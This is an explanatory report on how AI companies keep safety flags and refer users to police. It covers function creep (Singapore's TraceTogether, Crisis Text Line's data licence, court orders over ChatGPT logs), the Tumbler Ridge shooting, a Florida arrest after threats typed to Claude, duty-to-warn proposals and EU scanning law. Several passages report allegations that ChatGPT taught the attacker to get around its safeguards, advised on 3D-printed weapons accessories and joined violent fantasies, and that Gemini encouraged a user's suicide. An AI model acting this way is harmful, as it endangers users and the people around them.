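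Even so, the differences are hard to explain by need alone. Anthropic's limit for the scores of flagged chats is about 85 times OpenAI's normal limit for classifier outputs, although both companies look for similar kinds of misuse. Neither company's schedule includes figures on how quickly a warning loses its value, how often an old score has helped identify a returning offender, or how many flags were wrong. Anthropic may have such figures in its internal assessments, which the GDPR requires it to document but not to publish.

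## How stored data was put to new uses in Singapore, at Crisis Text Line and in the ChatGPT lawsuit

A retention schedule limits how long a company keeps a record, but someone may think of another use before the company deletes it. Critics often call this function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications used the term every year, but nobody had written a paper on what it meant. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is properly for. The system starts to do a different job, but the change looks too small for anyone to treat it as a decision.

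Suppose a company keeps suicide flags so that its assistant can show a crisis line, and its staff then start checking those flags when they review accounts for suspension. The classifier and the database haven't changed, and the staff may think of this as one more search, but a record meant to help the user has become a reason to suspect them.

If the company instead announces that it wants to use the flags in this way, explains why and lets people object first, it has openly decided to change the use. According to Koops, function creep differs from innovation in that nobody sufficiently acknowledges that the change needs discussion. A company can still openly decide on a bad use, and function creep can lead to a use that most people would have accepted if asked.

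An essay from the AI Now Institute criticizes definitions like Koops's for treating function creep as an exception. It argues that being easy to repurpose is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people should expect function creep wherever an organization holds data. That seems a sensible assumption for anyone designing a store of safety records.

### TraceTogether and the Singapore police

Singapore's government introduced TraceTogether early in the coronavirus pandemic. The app used Bluetooth to record which other users' phones had been nearby, so officials could trace an infected person's contacts. The government promised to use the data only to contain the virus, according to Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021).

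The police nevertheless asked for TraceTogether data when they investigated a murder committed in May 2020. The public learned of this only in January 2021, when ministers faced questions in Parliament. Baharudin (2021) reported in The Straits Times that Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the app, disclosed the murder investigation a day after a colleague had spoken about police access. K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, said the police would seek the data only for very serious offences. He conceded that no legislation required this limit, which depended on police discretion.

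It seems that nobody deliberately chose to give the police this data. Their access came from an existing general power, section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*, opposition leader Singh (2021) criticized the government for not realizing that section 20 applied to the app. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, his party colleague Lim (2021) said the government could have avoided the uproar by being clear about police powers from the start instead of giving blanket assurances. The promise was therefore unreliable from the first day, even if the people who made it believed it.

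Parliament passed an urgent law on February 2, 2021. It lets the police use contact-tracing data only for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and drug trafficking, and the government needs Parliament's approval to add more, according to the South China Morning Post. Officials who misuse the data can go to jail, and public agencies must delete it after the pandemic, Chandran (2021) reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Prosecutors cannot use the data in a separate trial for a related but less serious offence, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021). The limits do not cover de-identified data, according to Smart Nation Singapore's *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*.

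The law considerably narrowed a general police power, but it formally approved, for as long as the data exists, a use that the government had first ruled out. The data did not help the murder inquiry, because the suspect did not have the app on his phone. Shanmugam later stated in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that the police had not used TraceTogether data in any investigation since.

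### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. It has to store conversations so that one counselor can take over from another and a texter can come back hours or days later. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, founding board member boyd (2022) describes how the board later approved other uses of the stored conversations.

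Crisis Text Line first used past conversations to train new counselors, then to improve software that reads incoming messages at busy times and moves the people in most physical danger to the front of the queue. Later it gave outside researchers limited access, after vetting their proposals and removing identifying details. These uses all had some connection to helping people in crisis. The board refused several other uses, including offers to buy the data outright.

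In 2017 the charity's founder set up a for-profit company, Loris.ai, with the board's permission. Crisis Text Line kept a significant share in it and let it use conversations stripped of identifying details. According to boyd, some board members hoped Loris would help pay for the crisis service, while she hoped it would teach more people how to handle a crisis. Loris used the conversations to develop software for customer service agents.

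Crisis Text Line once ruled out commercial use of its data. An archived page from February 2016 shows that it promised researchers "no commercial use. Never ever ever." Reierson (2024), a former volunteer, found the page and describes it in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*. The charity had removed the promise by July 29, 2017. Loris was founded that November and received a license to the data in January 2018, when the same person was chief executive of both organizations. The terms for texters were different and gave the charity broad control over the data for any purpose. Megan Ranney, a member of the charity's data ethics committee, said the charity had not told the committee about Loris.

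Politico revealed the arrangement on January 28, 2022. Three days later Crisis Text Line stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete the data it held, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. The charity said that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020, and that every texter had consented because an automatic reply to their first message contained its terms. Few people read terms of service while they are thinking about suicide, and boyd writes that terms of service are not consent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, had earlier supported the charity's work on sharing scrubbed data with academics. But EPIC (2022) said that commercial research on crisis messages crossed an ethical line even if the messages were thoroughly scrubbed.

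Deleting the data may not have undone its use, because a model can keep what it has learned from text after its developer deletes that text. Loris had advertised that the intelligence at the core of its AI came from nearly 200 million messages, though it told Politico that the AI had since come to include data from businesses. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to address this problem by attaching purpose limits to models.

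Shout, a UK helpline that runs on Crisis Text Line's software, had a stricter contract, which seems to have protected its texters. The contract allowed the American charity to use Shout's anonymized data only to provide and improve the software. Shout told the BBC that none of its data had gone to Loris.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other news organizations later joined it. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their journalism. OpenAI told users it would permanently remove their deleted chats within 30 days, unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons.

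In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", a few days after the news organizations asked for the order. OpenAI's chief operating officer told users about it on June 5 in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). The order covered free accounts, most paid ones and business customers who used the API without zero data retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system, which only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations.

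OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on June 26. He suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for a legal process, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. This would probably have surprised users who had read only that deletion takes 30 days.

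OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI agreed to keep what it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts associated with about 90 web domains, wherever their users were, so those users still can't rely on deleting a chat to erase it. Most of these domains seem to belong to small news sites, so the plaintiffs presumably suspected the sites of using ChatGPT to rewrite articles.

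### The logs that OpenAI had to disclose

The news organizations later obtained logs that did not include these deleted chats. They had first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, but the dispute narrowed to a sample of 20 million. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. In October 2025 Lightcap wrote that OpenAI would not hand over the preserved chats "at this time".

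Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025. OpenAI had offered to search it and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, which would have exposed far fewer people. Wang rejected that offer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she saw no demonstrated privacy risk, because OpenAI would de-identify the logs and a protective order would restrict their use. Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". OpenAI complied, but it complains that Wang also relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in another lawsuit, so one company's concession can weaken the position of a competitor's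 users.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, so they are more likely to contain copied articles. In July the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding that it could search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

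Both sides asked in September for a ruling without a trial. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), OpenAI told the court it had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million logs. That is about one per 830,000 logs. The court has since made smaller rulings, such as an October order in OpenAI's favor about a study the plaintiffs had cited. As of November 2, it had not decided the main question, whether training on the articles was lawful (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

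The preservation order was hardly function creep by Koops's definition, because a judge issued it in a public case and OpenAI argued against it twice. But the millions of people whose chats it covered had no part in the lawsuit, and most could learn of the order only after it took effect.

### When a purpose statement can prevent a new use

The pressure to reuse stored data came from the state in Singapore, from the data's commercial value at Crisis Text Line, and from litigation in the ChatGPT case. An organization's own statement of purpose can restrain only commercial reuse, because that is the only kind the organization decides on itself. Crisis Text Line could have kept its promise by not reusing the data commercially.

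Even then, the promise protects people only as far as rules prevent the organization from changing it. Crisis Text Line deleted a sentence from a web page and signed the license within six months. Under the GDPR, the new use would still have had to pass the compatibility test. Customer service software has no real link to suicide counseling, so Loris's use would almost certainly have failed that test if the messages still counted as personal data. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break their privacy promises, but it has limited power over charities. In March 2022, Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, asked the FTC to investigate how Crisis Text Line obtained consent.

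A promise to users does not release a company from a statute or a court order. Most privacy policies admit this, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* notes, but a company that left the warning out would still have to obey. In Singapore even the government's promise gave way to a power in the government's own criminal code. (A police referral that nobody has demanded is different, because the AI company chooses to make it and could restrict the practice in advance.)

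A company's main protection against demands from the state or a litigant is to hold less data. Wang's order could not cover prompts that OpenAI had never stored, and the Singapore police could get nothing from a phone without the app. The company must delete data, or destroy the key that makes it readable, before it has a duty to preserve that data. In American civil cases, that duty can begin once a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, and deleting evidence afterwards can lead to sanctions. An AI company that expects lawsuits over suicides or attacks may therefore already have to keep the relevant safety records, even if its published schedule calls for deleting them.

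### Erasure rights and foreign court orders

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in several situations, for example when a company no longer needs it. While the preservation order applied to European users' chats, from May to September 2025, OpenAI risked punishment in New York if it deleted them and a fine in Europe if it kept them. Lightcap did not answer directly when asked whether the order violated the GDPR. He wrote that OpenAI was complying because it had to follow the law.

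Article 17 has an exception for legal obligations, but only those under EU or member-state law, so an American order does not qualify by itself. A second exception covers data necessary for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims", and its wording is not limited to European courts. OpenAI could plausibly use it to keep a chat in which someone asked for the text of a Times article. But the order also covered chats like a French user's deleted conversation about her divorce, which would be much harder to argue was necessary for a copyright case.

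Article 48 deals with foreign courts more directly. An order from outside the EU to transfer or disclose personal data is recognized or enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Companies can still use the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, including one for transfers necessary for legal claims. Article 48 has limited bearing on an order merely to keep data, because keeping data is neither transfer nor disclosure. It would matter more for the 20 million logs if the sample included European users who could still be identified from the text.

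In *Aérospatiale* (1987) the US Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not take away an American court's power to order it, although the court should consider the other country's interests. A company can therefore cite Article 48 in a New York court, but the court may still order disclosure.

European courts can order disclosure too, but they have to weigh the effects on people outside the dispute. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a customer wanted a Swedish builder's staff register, kept for tax inspections, as evidence of the hours worked. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the register was a new use that the GDPR covered. The national court had to balance the workers' interests against the need for evidence and consider measures such as replacing their names with codes. A court following that approach would have had to look closely at OpenAI's offer to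 search the sample first.

The parties resolved most of the conflict themselves by releasing the European, Swiss and British data. The release depends on where a request came from, so chats a German had while on holiday in New York would apparently stay in storage. European accounts on the listed domains also remain covered, and two of those domains have Spanish addresses.

### Whether refusing a new use costs lives or justice

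Strict purpose limits can do harm. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information argued in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* that "it is not in the public interest to completely deny the Police access" to contact tracing data when public safety or justice is at stake. It would be difficult to tell a murdered woman's family that the state had a record of who had been near her but had promised not to look at it. At Crisis Text Line, boyd thought it would be unethical not to train counselors on earlier conversations. The triage software uses one person's messages to help another without asking either of them, but it may get help to someone during a suicide attempt in time to save them.

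The ChatGPT case is also harder to judge than OpenAI's privacy complaints suggest. The news organizations accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its own data. If that is true, a court could not let OpenAI choose which logs to hand over. The 24 reproductions are useful evidence for OpenAI too, and they are more convincing because its opponents can check the same sample. Parents who sue an AI company over their child's suicide may also need flags and chats that a strict deletion policy would have destroyed.

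However, broken promises can also lead to deaths. TraceTogether could detect a contact only if both people used it. Nearly 80% of Singapore's population did by February 2021, so if users and non-users mixed evenly, the system could detect about 64% of contacts (0.8 × 0.8). If distrust had reduced participation to a hypothetical 70%, that share would have fallen to 49%, and the system would have missed almost a quarter of the contacts it used to find. The same problem affects any service that depends on people's willingness to take part. A suicidal person who expects a helpline or an assistant to pass on their words may not write, and nobody can count the people who stay away for this reason.

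The benefits also vary widely. Triage directly helps the people Crisis Text Line exists to serve, while Loris's software served companies with call centers. TraceTogether data has not helped solve any crimes so far, although that does not prove it never could. Disclosing a de-identified sample under a protective order seems a defensible way to settle a dispute about what ChatGPT produces. Preserving everyone's deleted chats was much harder to justify, and the lawsuit continued without difficulty after the parties agreed to stop preserving them.

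Singapore's law is probably the best model of the three for a justified exception. Legislators debated it in public, and it lists the crimes for which the data can be used, punishes misuse and requires eventual deletion. It would have been better if Parliament had passed it before people installed the app, so they could decide whether to accept it.

A future parliament could still add an eighth category to Singapore's statutory list by an ordinary vote, but it would at least have to do so openly. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) quotes a Swedish committee that considered it hardly thinkable to extend surveillance powers meant for terrorism to serious crime in general. Legislators can change their minds about such limits after one shocking case.

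## Safety flags and the police in the Tumbler Ridge and Florida cases

An AI company can give a safety record to the police without waiting for a court order. In June 2025 OpenAI considered reporting a user to the police and decided against it. Eight months later that user killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a user, and sheriff's deputies in Florida arrested her over messages she had typed only to Claude.

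### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems were scanning for misuse, including possible help with violence, when they flagged the ChatGPT account of a young woman in British Columbia, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the account. Some of them recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI closed the account instead.

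OpenAI's policy reserved police referrals for "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company also told The Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. Both statements appear in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm that wants to represent people affected by the attack.

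On February 10, 2026, the user, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself, DW reports. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

OpenAI has not published a list of what it had kept, but it evidently still held enough to connect the closed account with the attacker eight months later. In a February 26 letter to the Canadian government, its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), disclosed that the attacker had also used a second account. OpenAI's system for recognizing banned users who return missed her, and the company found the second account only after her name became public. That account presumably contained her name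 or something that led to it, so OpenAI probably had the information it needed to find her and failed to match it.

Later reports suggest that the second account mattered. In September an American journalist published some of her conversations, which indicate that ChatGPT taught her how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). A November report alleges that in the months before the attack, ChatGPT advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories and joined in violent fantasies (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). OpenAI had closed the first account in June, so any such chats were presumably on the second.

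### What OpenAI changed and how Canada responded

The federal government summoned OpenAI's safety officials to explain why the company had not alerted the police (The Wire Report, *Solomon summons OpenAI officials over Tumbler Ridge report*, 2026). Ministers met them on February 24 and later called the meeting "disappointing" (*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*). Two days after the meeting, O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds at which OpenAI's systems flag possible violence.

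O'Leary also described looser referral criteria. OpenAI can now report a user who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time, if its staff still see a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which probably means before the attack. If so, OpenAI may have relaxed its threshold while it still held a record that met the new one, without rechecking its older records. O'Leary did not mention any review of older cases.

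Altman apologized in April, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to Altman and obtained a commitment to include Canadian experts on mental health and law in OpenAI's threat assessment office, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. Victims' families have sued OpenAI for negligence, CTV News reports. British Columbia also hired lawyers in two countries to pursue the company, according to Burns's *B.C. eyes lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In September the province's attorney general asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

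British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating the shooting and ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), and the investigation was still under way at the end of October. In May, the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws, in a separate investigation of how the company developed and deployed ChatGPT.

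Canadian privacy law would probably have allowed a referral if OpenAI had identified an emergency. The federal act, PIPEDA, lets a company disclose personal data without consent when an emergency threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company must inform the person whose data it disclosed in writing without delay. Another provision lets a company report an offence it reasonably believes someone is about to commit, without having to tell that person.

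### The Florida arrest

Early on September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she was about to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. About 20 hours later she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages, and reviewers considered them serious enough to alert law enforcement, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026).

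Deputies arrested the woman at her home without incident. They charged her with making written threats, a felony that carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she had described using Claude like a "diary".

This account comes from the arrest report. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) appeared on October 5. The case may not be isolated. According to the headline of a Tom's Hardware article linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), at least three such conversations have reached the police since August.

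The two messages are hard to judge separately. Twenty hours after the first threat, she had not carried it out, which could mean she was venting. The second message, as quoted, mentions a gun but no target. Together they are much more worrying, so Anthropic's reviewers needed at least a day of history to assess them.

### From a flag to a prosecution

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness, but not to tell an employer. If the recipient, the kind of information or the conditions for sharing it change, the new disclosure needs its own justification. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to police referrals, which it divides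 into five stages. The table compares the two cases at each stage.

| Stage | Recipient | Purpose | Tumbler Ridge | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The AI model | Answering the user | Chats about gun violence | Threats against a sheriff's office |
| Detection | Monitoring software | Finding danger or rule-breaking | Flag in June 2025 | Flag in September 2026 |
| Review | Company staff | Deciding on a ban or referral | Ban without a referral | Decision to alert law enforcement |
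| Referral | Police | Preventing harm | None before the attack | Report by Anthropic |
| Later use | Prosecutors and courts | Punishing a crime | Police investigation after the attack | Written-threats charge |

At the detection stage, the conversation stays inside the company but gains a flag that can be kept longer than the conversation itself. At the review stage, a person reads the conversation. O'Leary wrote that the reviewers in June 2025 had to decide both whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to involve the police. These are separate purposes with very different consequences. A breach of the rules is enough for a ban, but it does not establish that anybody is in danger.

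The referral is the hardest step to reverse, because the company can delete its own copy of the conversation but not the one it has sent to the police. A referral starts with a suspicion raised by the company's own software, whereas in an emergency request, police who already suspect someone ask the company for data. Governments made 28 emergency requests to OpenAI in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

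The purpose changes again when prosecutors use the conversation to punish the person who wrote it. Florida's law on written threats covers a message sent in a way that lets another person view it. The woman could argue that she was writing to software, and prosecutors could answer that Anthropic's staff may read flagged chats. If a court accepted that answer, Anthropic's safety review would help make a private message a crime.

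Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge should approve any use of a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. They base this on an American law that restricts the use of addiction-treatment records against patients. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of another crime under the ordinary rules. This distinction seems sensible because if a user had driven to the sheriff's office with a gun, the chat would help prove what she intended, but without such conduct the whole case would rest on words she may never have meant another person to read.

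In the EU, the company would have to justify the referral under the GDPR, while the separate police directive would govern what the police did with the data.

### What six companies disclose about referrals

To examine what users can find out in advance, Cheon and colleagues also collected public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI in October 2026 and analyzed 27 of them against eight criteria. They based the criteria partly on American rules about when doctors, therapists and email providers may break confidentiality. A referral cannot be justified unless the "required" criteria are met. The "presumptive" criteria allow narrow exceptions that the company publishes beforehand, and the "recommended" criteria add protection.

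| Criterion | Strength | What the documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
| Human decision based on facts, with the deciding factors published | Required | Only OpenAI describes a human decision, and no company publishes the factors |
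| Police referral only for risks to others | Recommended | Only OpenAI sets this limit |
| Transfer of no more information than necessary | Required | Only Microsoft mentions limiting the amount |
| Separate control over punishment | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed, because it is a matter for lawmakers |
| Notice before and after | Required before, recommended after | Only OpenAI explains its procedure, and no company promises to tell users afterward |

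Cheon and colleagues' favorable findings on OpenAI depend on which of the company's documents takes priority. In its community safety notice, OpenAI describes referring cases of imminent and credible risk to others. In its privacy policy, updated later, it also allows itself to share data with governments to protect its rights and property. OpenAI does not explain which document prevails. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the notice, which is more specific. If the privacy policy prevails instead, no company limits referrals to serious or imminent harm.

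OpenAI's exclusion of self-harm is also incomplete. Altman's 2025 announcement, which is not among the 27 documents, made an exception for some suicidal minors.

Anthropic's terms are vaguer. Under them, the company may share information when it believes in good faith that this will prevent serious harm to a person or property, and it does not promise that a human will decide. Reviewers seem to have read the Florida messages before Anthropic reported them, so its practice may be more careful than its terms. Dellinger points to a clause in Anthropic's support pages about emergencies that may cause imminent physical harm or death. Cheon and colleagues did not count that clause because it appears in a policy on answering government requests.

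The silence about notifying users after a report is harder to defend. Five of the six companies say they generally tell users when a government requests their data. Google and Meta also promise to notify users once an emergency has passed, but neither promises this for reports it makes on its own initiative.

The study has considerable limits. Its three evaluators were all authors and worked from the same guidelines. They agreed unanimously on 41 of 48 judgments (eight for each company), but during the process they had settled the rule on conflicting documents and redone seven judgments. They all agreed on five items, including later notice, which no company mentions. On the other three (severity, the amount of information and advance notice), they agreed on only 11 of 18 judgments. The study covers American companies at one moment, and public documents may not match what staff do. Cheon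 and colleagues also make a moral choice when they assume that a company should use conversations only to answer the user unless it can justify another use. Someone who puts public safety first would set different criteria.

### Whether companies should have a duty to warn

American law lets AI companies report emergencies but does not generally require it. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) argues for a narrow duty based on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In that case, a patient told his clinicians he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who detained and then released him, and nobody warned her before he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim once they determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger. By Lior's count, 29 states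 now impose such a duty and 17 more permit a warning.

Lior thinks the duty might suit AI companies better than therapists in one respect, because companies have weaker confidentiality obligations to break. In a later article, Lior (2026) proposed that the duty should begin only after a system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the flag. OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account would meet that condition, but the flags in *Gavalas v. Google* might not. In that lawsuit, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it, and that the Gemini chatbot encouraged the son to kill himself.

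The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty* considers such a duty legally plausible because judges could extend existing state law without new legislation. But it asks whether people's devices would then have to report on them.

Lior acknowledges the main objections. Even trained therapists predict violence poorly, chats often name no victim, and a company that could be liable for what it knows might prefer to stop looking. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance, but a company could still design its service so that it can't read conversations.

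The number of false reports matters most. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that reviewers find 1,000 worrying accounts in a year, and five of those users would go on to attack someone. With a strict threshold, the company might refer 50 users, including two of the five. With a looser one, it might refer 500, including four. The looser threshold could help prevent two more attacks, but the company would also report 448 more people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI has reported more than 200 referrals, according to Bot Mutiny's post on OpenAI's October announcement, but that total does not show how many were mistaken.

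de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, considers a duty with tighter limits. Software would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as an attempt to build a biological weapon. Companies could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, and the police could not use the data for other purposes. Independent boards would check for function creep, and users could sue over improper access. De Mello Barreto suggests these safeguards because AI conversations reveal far more than the bank records that American law already requires banks to keep. But the proposal concerns catastrophic threats, so it would not have applied to an ordinary shooting. Extending it to every violent remark would remove much of what makes it narrow.

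Others worry that police referrals will stop people from seeking help. A man frightened by his thoughts of hurting his wife may be safer if he can discuss them with someone, and an assistant might persuade him to see a doctor. Cheon and colleagues cite research in which some patients hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared coercive treatment. They also cite studies that found that people viewed fewer sensitive Wikipedia articles and made fewer sensitive searches after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. This evidence makes the worry credible, but none of it measures what people tell chatbots after hearing about a referral.

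The case for a narrow duty is strongest when a reviewer has found both an intention to attack and concrete preparation. Cheon and colleagues would then allow a referral even without a known date or target, for example if a user had bought a gun for an attack. They would not refer someone who only vented anger or was writing fiction. It is unclear whether the Tumbler Ridge conversations of June 2025 met this standard, because OpenAI has not published the facts behind its decision. Nobody can know whether a police visit would have prevented the attack.

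### How long to keep flags under each approach

None of the eight criteria covers how long a company should keep a flag, and Lior does not propose a period. A duty to warn would probably make companies keep flags longer, because a company that could be sued for missing a danger would want evidence that someone had examined each flag and had a good reason to dismiss it. It might then keep detailed files on users it had found harmless. A law could reduce this problem by accepting a short log of the decision as proof.

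If the duty started only after human review, companies would have less reason to store unreviewed flags. But a company could also avoid the duty by letting flags expire unread, so a short storage period needs a deadline for reviewing the most serious flags.

De Mello Barreto suggests deleting the data after a defined period unless a warrant preserves it. This works when the police already know about a suspect. In Tumbler Ridge, the police didn't know about the account, so they had no reason to seek a warrant, and a six-month limit would have erased the record before the attack. A brief record of a ban, like the one for Carl, would need a longer limit.

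Keeping such records also lets a company reconsider old cases when it changes its criteria, as OpenAI might have done before February. But that would expose people to a police visit over words they wrote under an earlier rule, perhaps during a crisis that ended long ago. The company should look for recent evidence of danger before it reports an old conversation.

Concern about deterring users from speaking freely favors short retention periods, particularly for self-harm flags and threats that reviewers have dismissed. The company would have to publish those periods, because users who don't know that a flag will expire have no reason to speak more freely. Once the danger had passed, it would also have to tell people that it had referred them to the police, so that they could dispute the referral. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a company that corrects or erases data must inform everyone it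 sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If a company corrected a flag after learning that the person it had reported was writing a novel, it would normally have to tell the police, but they would decide under their own rules whether to delete their copy.

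## The EU's temporary law on scanning for child sexual abuse material

EU legislators have themselves set the permitted purposes and maximum retention period for one kind of safety record. *Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2021) allowed email and messaging companies to scan users' messages for child sexual abuse material. The companies could keep a suspected match only for five listed purposes and for no more than 12 months. The law expired in April 2026, and a very similar one replaced it in July.

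### Why scanning needed its own law

Until December 2020, the GDPR alone governed scanning for child sexual abuse material. Then a new telecoms code brought webmail, messaging and internet calls under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. The directive has no exception for such scanning, so companies could no longer scan messages on the basis of the GDPR alone. The 2021 regulation exempted companies that met its conditions from two articles of the directive.

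The regulation did not require anyone to scan, and companies still needed a legal basis under the GDPR. Google, Meta and the French social app Yubo cited vital interests, among other bases, while LinkedIn, Microsoft, Meta and Yubo cited public task. Both bases are hard for a private company to rely on.

An ordinary conversation with an AI assistant probably falls outside the regulation. The telecoms code covers services that let a limited number of people exchange messages and choose who receives them, and someone typing to Claude is writing to software. Although Anthropic is legally a person, nobody there writes the answers. A group chat between several people and an assistant is closer to a messaging service, unless messaging is only a minor feature of the product.

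An AI provider therefore probably doesn't need this exemption to scan chats, but it isn't bound by the exemption's limits either.

### The conditions on stored data

When a company identifies suspected abuse, Article 3 allows it to store the relevant data "solely for the purposes of":

- reporting it to the police or to an organization that fights child abuse;
- blocking the user's account or ending the service;
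- creating a hash, a digital signature that identifies copies of an image but cannot be turned back into it, if the material is reliably identified as abuse;
- letting the user seek redress;
- answering lawful requests from the police and courts.

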